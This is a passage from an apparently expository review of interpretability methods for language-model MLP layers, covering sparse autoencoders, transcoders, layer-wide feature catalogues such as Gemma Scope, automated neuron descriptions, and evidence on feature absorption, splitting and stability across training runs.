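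The plain transcoder's features were easier to describe than the SAE's, but it increased the loss more, contrary to what Dunefsky and colleagues had found with other models and a different way of enforcing sparsity. Its loss also got worse when the number of active features doubled, even though extra features should allow a closer fit. The table includes only two plain transcoders, so this may be an accident of training. Later researchers have tended to accept the result, and *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) concentrated its experiments on skip transcoders because of it. Plain transcoders are still used, though. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used existing ReLU transcoders, with 163,840 features each, for the Qwen-3 models.

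A catalogue made from a skip transcoder does not list everything the layer contributes, because part of the layer's output comes from the skip connection's matrix, W_skip, which has no features or descriptions. The scores rate only the features, so they do not reflect this omission. Paulo and colleagues left the interpretation of W_skip to future work. The omission may be tolerable, since a linear map cannot compute a conjunction such as "ice cream", and conjunctions are much of what makes MLP layers interesting.

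### A test with known neurons

None of these scores shows whether a dictionary has found the units the model uses, because in an ordinary model nobody knows what those units are. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) therefore built a model whose units are known. It has five layers and writes simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and a TopK step lets only eight of them be active at a time. The layer's output is thus exactly a sum of eight known vectors, the kind of structure that SAEs and transcoders are designed to recover.

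Unlike the neurons in Anthropic's sparse models, most of these neurons seem to have a fairly clear meaning. On a test similar to the one Paulo and colleagues used, they scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Children's stories are a much narrower kind of text, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of one MLP layer and a transcoder on its input and output. They gave each model the correct number of features and the correct number of active features. For each true output vector, they found the closest learned one. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, while the best of 8,192 random directions would reach about 0.24. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about a quarter of the SAE's.

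Korznikov and colleagues think this surprising result arises because the SAE has the easier task. The SAE receives the vector it must reconstruct, while the transcoder must predict that vector from the layer's input. In their view, many sets of directions can reconstruct the output well, but only some of them match the model's own. Fewer sets also capture the relation between input and output.

The transcoder may have done better because it has the same form as the layer it is trained to reproduce. It stayed ahead when the researchers tried other numbers of active features and other sparsity rules, but every version was still a single wide layer with sparse activity, like the layer under study. The MLP layers of ordinary models are much less sparse. The average transcoder vector was also only a rough match, scoring 0.709, well short of 1, even though there was a true answer to find and the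 settings were right.

### Features as groups of neurons

SAEs and transcoders both learn their directions from scratch. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, instead built each feature out of a limited set of the model's own neurons. They used semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, which splits a table of activations into two smaller tables:

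A ≈ Z Y

A has one row per neuron and one column per token in a collection of texts. Each column of Z is a feature, with one weight per neuron. Y holds the strength of each feature on each token and can't be negative, so features can only add to one another. The algorithm improves Z and Y in turn. In each column of Z, it keeps the largest weights and sets the rest to zero.

In an invented example, a "Monday" feature gives neuron 1 a weight of 2 and neuron 2 a weight of 1, while a "Tuesday" feature gives neuron 1 a weight of 2 and neuron 3 a weight of 1. On a token with a strength of 3 for "Monday", the three neurons then have activations of 6, 3 and 0. Neuron 1 is active for both features, so it looks polysemantic if one expects each neuron to represent a single day. The weights also determine what a feature writes to the residual stream, which is the sum of its neurons' output vectors, each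 multiplied by that neuron's weight.

It is less clear whether features are small groups of neurons. Nanda's replication suggests that most are not. But Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse layers, and found that each sparse neuron corresponded mostly to about 20 ordinary ones, while each ordinary neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones.

Shafran and colleagues compared their features, which are groups of neurons, with SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The two kinds did about equally well at recognising text about the concept in a feature's description. The researchers also tested steering, which means amplifying a feature to see whether the model starts writing about the concept. They had each model continue the words "I think that" while they amplified or reversed a feature at seven strengths, and GPT-4o-mini rated the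 continuations for fluency and how well they expressed the concept. The neuron groups steered better than SAE features in all the layers tested. They also often matched or beat directions made by a supervised method, which subtracts the model's average activation on neutral sentences from its average on sentences about the concept.

The steering result is promising, but the comparison favours the new method in some ways. The factorisation had only 100 features, which probably cover broad concepts. The public SAEs have many thousands, from which the researchers sampled 100 at random, and rare or narrow features may be harder to steer towards. The neuron groups also beat SAEs of the same size that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same texts, but Bricken and colleagues had found that SAEs need a great deal of data, so the small collection of texts may have put them at a disadvantage. Shafran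 and colleagues tested the factorisation with fewer than 500 features, and nobody has yet shown that it works with thousands.

In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven weekdays have some neurons in common. Amplifying these shared neurons raised the logits of every weekday by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons found only in the Thursday feature raised the logit of "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered those of most other days, although "Wednesday" rose by 0.6. The model seems to represent a particular day as "weekday" plus a correction. This is a kind of composition, but all the neurons are in the same layer, so it does not show that the model computes a feature in one layer from features in earlier ones.

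### What each method reads and rebuilds

| Method | Reads | Reconstructs | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Activations at one point, such as an MLP layer's neurons or output | The same activations | How the layer computed them |
| Transcoder | The MLP layer's input | The layer's output | Which neurons did the work |
| Skip transcoder | The MLP layer's input | The layer's output, partly through a linear map | Which neurons did the work, or what the linear map represents |
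| Matrix factorisation | The neurons' activations on a fixed set of texts | The same activations | What in the layer's input activates a group |

A transcoder can miss cancellation between neurons, which is easy to overlook because its features look so much like neurons. Suppose again that the "ice cream" neuron also responds to closing brackets, and that other neurons cancel its dessert output whenever a bracket appears. A transcoder could learn one feature for the phrase and another for brackets, and the bracket feature would have no dessert output. These features would describe the layer's overall behaviour correctly and be much easier to read, but they would not show the cancellation. If an unusual text upset the balance between those neurons, the model would respond to a bracket in a way that the transcoder does not predict.

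## Catalogues that cover every layer

Researchers built many of these dictionaries to test a method, often on one or a few layers of a model. Several groups have since released collections that cover every layer, so others can look up neurons or features without training anything themselves.

### Why coverage matters

A catalogue of every layer can guide reverse engineering by showing researchers roughly what to expect. Suppose someone wants to know how a model recognises that a number counts people. If early layers mostly merge tokens into words, and features for properties like this one usually appear in the middle layers, the search can start there and treat whole words as the inputs. If the catalogue's descriptions are wrong, though, they would send the search to the wrong place.

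Isolated examples are a poor substitute for a full catalogue, because researchers tend to publish the features that are easiest to explain. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) presented features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to both text and pictures. They chose the first features they examined in detail because these were straightforward to interpret, and said that they were not a representative sample. Readers who see only these features can't tell how common such features are or what the rest look like.

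Claims about depth also require comparable coverage of all layers. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs only on the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because they expected to find abstract features there. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI trained its SAEs for GPT-4 about five sixths of the way through. If GPT-4's features turned out to be less abstract, depth would be only one possible reason, since the two groups also used different models, training texts and dictionary sizes.

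Using the same settings at every layer removes most of these differences. But if one layer represents ten times as many features as another, a dictionary of the same size will capture a smaller share of them.

Circuit tracing is another reason to cover every layer. A computation usually passes through several layers, and any layer without a dictionary leaves a gap in the trace. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) consider a comprehensive set of SAEs essential for circuit tracing in larger models.

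### What an entry needs

An entry has to identify its unit by model, layer, place within the block and number, because feature 500 of one SAE is unrelated to feature 500 of another. For the invented "ice cream" neuron, the entry should show texts from the whole range of activation strengths. If the neuron also responded weakly to closing brackets, the weaker examples would show it. The entry should also list the tokens that the neuron promotes, such as " sundae", and give a short description of the neuron, along with the description's score on new text. It should link to related entries, such as the one for the dessert neuron, which the "ice cream" neuron connects to with a weight of 0.8.

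A catalogue entry should list a feature's effect on the output separately from its activation, because the most active features are often not the most important ones. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers was among the five whose removal most weakened the correct answer, "Sacramento", relative to "Albany", but it was only the 70th most active feature on the prompt. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects, although Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

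OpenAI's 2023 dataset of GPT-2 neurons has most of these parts. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, it includes top, intermediate and random examples for each neuron, as well as connection weights between neurons in different layers. The documentation also describes small errors in the recorded activations, which arose because OpenAI ran the models with a slightly different version of GELU from the original. In GPT-2 Small, the median error is 0.009, and one value in a thousand is off by more than about 0.17.

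### The catalogues and their scope

The simplest catalogue is Neuroscope, a website by Nanda showing the text that most activates every neuron in several small language models, including GPT-2 and SoLU models. Readers have to find the patterns themselves, and top examples from a single dataset can be misleading, as the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues showed.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a description of every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each.

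Gemma Scope catalogues learned features instead of neurons. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SAEs at three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP layer. The SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap.

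Only a minority of these features describe MLP layers. Among the SAEs that come in the same sizes for every layer, 136 reconstruct MLP outputs, and together they have about 8.3 million features. The release also includes a set of transcoders for the MLP layers of the 2B model. The project used more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 million gigabytes of activations.

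Llama Scope devotes a larger share of its dictionaries to the MLP layers. For each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, He et al. trained SAEs at the same three places and a transcoder for the MLP layer, each in two sizes, for a total of 256 dictionaries.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs and transcoders with about 16,000 or 256,000 features, and the transcoders come with and without a linear shortcut. There are also versions for the instruction-tuned models. Some dictionaries come in several versions trained from different random initial weights, so researchers can check which features recur. The two smallest models also have cross-layer transcoders.

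Two suites cover Alibaba's Qwen models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen team, has SAEs for every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters, but only for the residual stream. Two of the seven are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs and each token passes through only a few of them. An SAE on the residual stream cannot show which of these MLPs produced a feature. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is more useful for studying MLP layers because its suite, Qwen3-Instruct SAE, covers the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream in every layer of two smaller models.

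| Catalogue | Models | Layers | Coverage | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscope | Small models, including GPT-2 and SoLU models | All | MLP neurons | Top examples for each neuron |
| OpenAI's neuron descriptions | GPT-2 XL | All 48 | MLP neurons | 307,200 descriptions |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; partly 27B | All; three in 27B | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream; transcoders for 2B; only the residual stream for 27B | Over 400 SAEs and 30 million features |
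| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | All 32 | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream; transcoders | 256 dictionaries with about 32,000 or 128,000 features |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream; transcoders | About 16,000 or 256,000 features per dictionary; up to a million at four depths |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | All | Residual stream | 14 groups of SAEs with about 32,000 to 128,000 features each |
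| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B; partly 8B | All; some in 8B | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream; only the residual stream for 8B | Millions of features |

Readers can browse many of these features on Neuronpedia, a website with a page of examples and statistics for each one. It hosts the interactive versions of both Gemma suites, and for Gemma Scope 2 it also shows graphs of how transcoder features connect on a particular prompt.

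The dictionaries only partly reconstruct the activations they are trained on. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates four Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text. The best had about 64,000 features, with an average of 118 active per token, and left 12% of the variance unexplained. The worst had about 16,000 features, with an average of 38 active per token, and left 23% unexplained.

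An MLP dictionary can miss much of what the layer writes and still raise the model's loss only slightly when its reconstruction replaces the layer's output. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing the residual stream with its SAE reconstruction increased the loss more than replacing an MLP layer's output did, even though the SAEs left a similar share of the variance unexplained. They suggest this is probably because one layer's output is usually a small part of the stream, so the model can tolerate a large error in it.

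### How one model describes another's neurons

Nobody can read the examples for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers use a language model to write the descriptions. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, set out the procedure that Bills and colleagues used:

1. Explain. Run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens and select the five with the highest activations for the neuron. GPT-4 receives these excerpts, with the activation on each token, and writes a short description.
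2. Simulate. Give GPT-4 the description and some new excerpts, without the neuron's activations, and have it predict the activation on each token.
3. Score. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0.

One such description is "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment", an example from a report by The Decoder, a technology news site.

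A description can score highly even if it misses one of a neuron's meanings. Suppose the "ice cream" neuron has an activation of 0.5 on " cream" and 0.3 on a closing bracket in a six-token excerpt, and 0 on the rest. The simulator, given the description "the phrase ice cream", predicts 10 on " cream" and 0 everywhere else. The difference in scale does not affect the correlation, which is 0.83 even though the description leaves out brackets.

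The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. In its announcement, under the same title, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 describe random neurons and GPT-3.5 simulate them, the average score was about 0.12.

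Some of this may be due to the method. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and activations with the plain excerpt and a list of its most activating tokens. When GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, this raised the average score for random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 and cut the length of the prompt by more than half. But with GPT-4, the new format made no significant difference. OpenAI had more success when it had GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

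The scores also vary with depth. The thousand best-described neurons are mostly in the early layers, and OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain. Later neurons might have more complex meanings or be more polysemantic, or five short excerpts might be too little context to recognise what they detect. In any of these cases, the descriptions are least reliable in the layers where abstract features are supposed to be, which is a problem for anyone using them to compare layers.

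### Stricter tests of the descriptions

Correlation doesn't show whether a description is too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, therefore treats a description as a classifier that predicts which texts activate a feature. Its example is a feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't". In an invented sample of 100 passages containing "stop", 40 have one of these words before it. The description "the word stop" identifies all 40, so its recall is 100%, but its precision is 40% because it also includes the other 60. If 25 of the 40 have "don't", the description "stop after don't" has 100% precision but 62.5% recall.

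*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies a test of this kind to OpenAI's descriptions, checking whether a neuron responds to all the texts that refer to the stated concept and to no others. It also intervenes on the neuron to test whether the neuron carries that concept. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates and little or no causal support.

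McDougall and colleagues also used classification to test features in Gemma Scope 2, much as Paulo and colleagues did for their transcoders. Features that were active less often tended to score better. The results of such tests depend on which texts are chosen as examples that don't activate the feature. If these are random passages, the description "desserts" might score as well for the "ice cream" neuron as a more precise one, because few random passages mention any dessert. Some researchers therefore include closely related texts as distractors, according to Feldhus and Kopf's *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025).

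Most of these tests examine only what activates a feature. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences, and the same texts would activate it in either case. To tell these roles apart, researchers can activate the neuron artificially and check whether capital letters become more likely.

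Feldhus and Kopf consider such interventions the most rigorous kind of test, but they found that most automated measures still rely on correlations. In a 2025 output-based approach, Gur-Arieh and colleagues included the effect on the output in the description and asked people whether that effect matched the wording. The 2026 ROTATE method uses the weights more directly, taking its candidate themes from a neuron's input and output vectors.

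Feldhus and Kopf also question the reliability of the models that write and test the descriptions. A high simulation score may partly reflect the simulator's ability to guess patterns, and a describing model might favour simple concepts, such as city names, over relations, such as subject-verb agreement. This bias would again affect comparisons between layers, because it could make relational features look simpler than they are.

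### An atlas of feature groups

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped the entries of such catalogues to make them easier to interpret. They recorded how SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B respond to many tasks, then clustered features with similar responses into "parcels", a term from brain mapping. They tried between 10 and 300 parcels and chose 270, which scored best on a combined measure of cluster quality, description quality and how little the parcels overlap.

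Texts that most activated the same parcel had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.43 for texts from different parcels. Parcel descriptions predicted activations on new data better than descriptions of random clusters or single neurons did. Suppressing parcels linked to a capability lowered the model's probability for the correct answer more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. Many parcels had a counterpart with a similar meaning in the other models.

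These results suggest that features form groups with some functional meaning, but the number of groups, 270, is less certain. It is close to the highest number Sun and colleagues tried, so a finer division might have scored better.

The atlas also has a hierarchy that runs from perception through representation and abstraction to application. These levels are categories based on educational psychology, not layers of the network. For example, one parcel for detecting contradictions contains features from layers 4 to 7, 11, 13 and 15. The atlas is useful for finding features with related functions, but its hierarchy does not show that a model computes abstract features in later layers.

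### Concepts without an entry

A catalogue can include every layer and still omit most of what each layer represents. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

To search for a concept, they gave the model a prompt that named it, took the five most active features on the last token, and had the model describe each one. A person then decided whether any of the descriptions was specifically about the concept. This may have missed features that were less active or poorly described, so coverage could be somewhat higher than measured.

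How often a concept occurs in the training data largely determines whether it gets its own feature. Templeton and colleagues tested this with 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. If N is the number of features in an SAE that ever activate, a concept has roughly an even chance of having a feature when

frequency of the concept ≈ 1 / N

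In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million working features (N). A concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens therefore has about a 50% chance of having a feature. An SAE would need roughly a billion working features to have the same chance of covering a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

Training methods have improved since, and the Qwen team reports that almost none of the features in its SAEs are inactive. But the dictionaries that cover every layer are much smaller. If the same relation held for an SAE with 16,000 features, a concept would have to occur about once every 16,000 tokens to have an even chance of being included. This estimate is rough because the relation comes from much larger dictionaries at one layer of one model, but it suggests that these catalogues contain mainly common concepts.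 If later layers represent more rare and specific concepts than early ones, dictionaries of equal size will understate the difference between layers.

A missing entry does not mean the model lacks the information, because other entries could together represent the concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

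### The dispute over usefulness

Google DeepMind, which built two of the largest open suites, became more sceptical of SAEs in 2025. Feldhus and Kopf report that Smith and colleagues found SAEs performed worse than linear probes on practical tasks. Probes probably do better because they are trained to detect the property in question and can use the whole activation vector, including the part that an SAE fails to reconstruct. An SAE is trained without reference to the task, so it may have no feature that matches the property.

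In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues wrote that over the past year they had become less excited about inventing new kinds of SAE and more interested in tracing large circuits and in practical uses, such as finding why a model behaves strangely. They also encouraged others to compare SAEs with simple alternatives. There is a reasonable case for spending less on ever larger catalogues, given training costs as high as Gemma Scope's and no agreed measure of a good dictionary.

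The main reply is that researchers can only train a probe for a property they have already thought of, whereas a catalogue may contain a feature for one they haven't. The Qwen team describes a case in which a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked features by their activation on the faulty answer and found one for Chinese text. Suppressing it removed the Chinese from the answer.

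The problem in this example was visible in the output, so anyone who saw the Chinese text could have trained a probe for it or found a suitable direction by comparing Chinese and English passages. The Kobe Bryant prompt is a better example of discovery. Nothing in the model's answer suggests the Lakers, but Templeton and colleagues found the Lakers feature by ranking all the active features by their effect on the answer, without deciding in advance what to look for.

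Comparing layers also requires discovering features. Probes trained for a fixed list of properties would show only where those properties can be decoded. For this use, probes' advantage as detectors matters less than the catalogues' missing concepts and unreliable descriptions, especially if both problems are worse in later layers.

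## Whether catalogue entries are the model's own units

Comparing layers by their catalogues assumes that the entries are the model's own units. If two dictionaries trained on the same layer contain different features, then a difference between the catalogues for layers 5 and 20 may come from the dictionaries rather than the layers. Better descriptions would not solve this problem, because an accurately described entry can still be a product of how researchers trained the dictionary.

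### Four tests

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. That is, no other set would do equally well, the set leaves nothing out, and none of its units breaks down into smaller ones. Nobody can check this directly in an ordinary model, because its true units are unknown, but one can test for some of the consequences:

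- **Stability.** The feature reappears when researchers retrain the dictionary from different random weights or with a different number of features.
- **Causal effect.** Removing or amplifying the feature changes the model's output in the way its description suggests.
- **Absence in untrained networks.** A dictionary trained on a network with random weights does not contain the feature.
- **Completeness.** The dictionary reconstructs the activations well enough that little of what the layer represents is missing.

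Passing one test is weak evidence that a catalogue entry is one of the model's own units. For example, a large enough change to the activations along almost any direction will alter the model's output, so a causal effect alone does not distinguish the model's own directions from others.

### Larger dictionaries split and combine features

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one feature often becomes several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. The three base64 features that Bricken and colleagues described were a single feature in a smaller dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 0 has one feature for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". The paper describes such splits as fairly harmless, since both parts are easy to find and some tasks require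 the finer distinction.

Leask and colleagues found that larger SAEs contain information that smaller ones miss, in addition to splitting the smaller ones' features. They compared eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, by adding single features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If a feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one already there, adding it usually made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE then counted the same information twice. Adding features below that threshold usually improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 fell below the threshold when compared with the smallest. One of these responds to "make sure", and the closest features in the smallest SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it.

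Larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE might learn these six features and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one has room for a feature for each of the nine combinations, and then needs only one active feature for the blue square. The sparsity penalty favours this even though "blue square" adds nothing to "blue" and "square".

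To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE split the direction for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled features that smaller SAEs learn directly from the activations.

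There is strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The evidence that features are not atomic is less direct, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the model might still use a direction as a whole even if it can be split into meaningful parts. Another reading, suggested by the neurons that weekday features share in GPT-2 Large, is that splitting partly reflects how the model combines its neurons.

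### Absorption

Absorption is more troublesome than splitting because it leaves a general feature that fails to activate on some inputs that fit its description. Chanin and colleagues studied an SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with "S", with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it does not activate on " short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activates instead.

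The researchers gave the model prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked it to continue the pattern. For " short", removing feature 1085 lowered the score of the correct letter far more than removing any other feature. Feature 1085's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the cosine for feature 6510. However, feature 1085 is about five times as active on " short" as feature 6510 is on other tokens, so it supplies a similar amount of the "S" direction. When the researchers took that component out of feature 1085 and repeated the test, removing the feature no longer had an effect.

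The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let s and h be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short". A token such as " snake" contributes s, and " short" contributes s + h. One dictionary keeps the two directions separate. Another replaces h with the combined direction (s + h)/√2, and its general "starts with S" feature does not activate on " short". With a penalty of λ per unit of activation, the two dictionaries compare as follows.

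| Dictionary | Active on " snake" | Active on " short" | Penalty on " snake" | Penalty on " short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | s with strength 1 | s and h, each with strength 1 | λ | 2λ |
| Absorbing | s with strength 1 | combined direction with strength 1.41 | λ | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both tokens perfectly, so training favours the absorbing one. Chanin and colleagues proved a result of this kind and confirmed it on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the detector for the more general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present.

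They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where one feature takes over completely. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved information about the first letter to another position. This evidence comes from the residual stream, so it is less clear how common absorption is in MLP dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found none in the MLP SAEs they trained, but they warn that the existing measure may not suit MLP layers.

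Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, are meant to counter absorption. The first group of features in the dictionary has to reconstruct the activations on its own, the first two groups have to do so together, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up these reconstruction errors.

Suppose the first group contains only the "starts with S" feature and the second adds a feature for "short". On " short", the separate dictionary has an error of 1 after the first group, because h is missing, and none after the second. The absorbing dictionary has an error of 2 after the first group, because its general feature is inactive. The totals, including the penalty, are 1 + 2λ and 2 + 1.41λ, so absorption gives the lower total only if λ is above about 1.7. With an ordinary SAE, absorption gives the lower total for any λ above zero.

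This training therefore protects general features that end up in an early group. The ordinary incentive still applies between features in the same group. The method also does not prevent a feature from combining a colour with a shape, or ensure that the dictionary finds rare features.

### Different seeds give different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose tested whether SAEs learn the same features from an MLP layer when only their random initial weights (set by a "seed") differ. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired the features one to one to maximize the pairs' average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

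Only 42% of the features were shared between dictionaries. In SAEs with about 131,000 features for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. The criterion is not especially strict, since a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Training more dictionaries slowly reduced the share of unmatched features. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in an average dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

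Features without a counterpart were harder to describe on average, but many had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on a detection test. Its cosine similarity to the feature paired with it in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A catalogue made from one training run is therefore likely to miss equally interpretable features that another run would have found.

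The best reply is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42%, because these SAEs were half the size and were trained on a different part of the model, and their features had to match only on the decoder side.

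Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Because unstable features were less active, the researchers masked four times as many of them, but masking stable features still did more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable features also tended to concern spelling, and 39% of their descriptions mentioned a "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

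The kind of SAE makes a large difference, as the results for layer 7 show.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active features, an idea related to Matryoshka training. The more stable types in the table reconstruct less, but this trade-off may be avoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several TopK SAEs, kept the ones that recurred most often and briefly retrained the resulting dictionary, which explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

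They also offer an explanation for the unstable features. If several features lie in one plane, many different sets of directions describe that plane equally well, and each run may settle on a different set. In an artificial example with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of the features shared a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

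In GPT-2, the unstable features from one run spanned roughly the same subspace as those from another, so they are more than noise. But the subspace is large, with an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole stream. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation may not cover every unstable feature.

Stability across runs is also a limited test of whether a feature is a real unit. Training favors absorbing "starts with S" into "short" in every run, so a feature like 1085 could recur in all of them. Recurrence shows that the method reliably produces the feature from this model, which is necessary for a real unit but not sufficient.

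### Convincing features from random networks

A good description is even weaker evidence. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. They kept the trained embeddings in some copies and randomised them in others. As a further control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

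Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE and then used the descriptions to judge which highlighted tokens activated them. Scores in the control were close to chance. In the larger models, features from trained and random networks got similar scores. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that features from a one-layer model with shuffled weights were clearly worse.

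The control suggests that the scores can come from the identity of the input tokens. As long as " ice" always has the same vector, even a random network turns it into a recognisable pattern, and an SAE can learn an " ice" feature. The feature's description will be accurate even though the network has learned nothing about ice. Heap and colleagues measured how token-specific each feature is by the entropy of the tokens that activate it. The entropy is 0 if a feature responds to a single token and about 2.1 if it responds equally to eight. It rose with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones.

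The result shows that the features of trained models could be artefacts even when their descriptions score highly, but it does not show that they are. Stability is a better test for artefacts. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though the descriptions could still score well.

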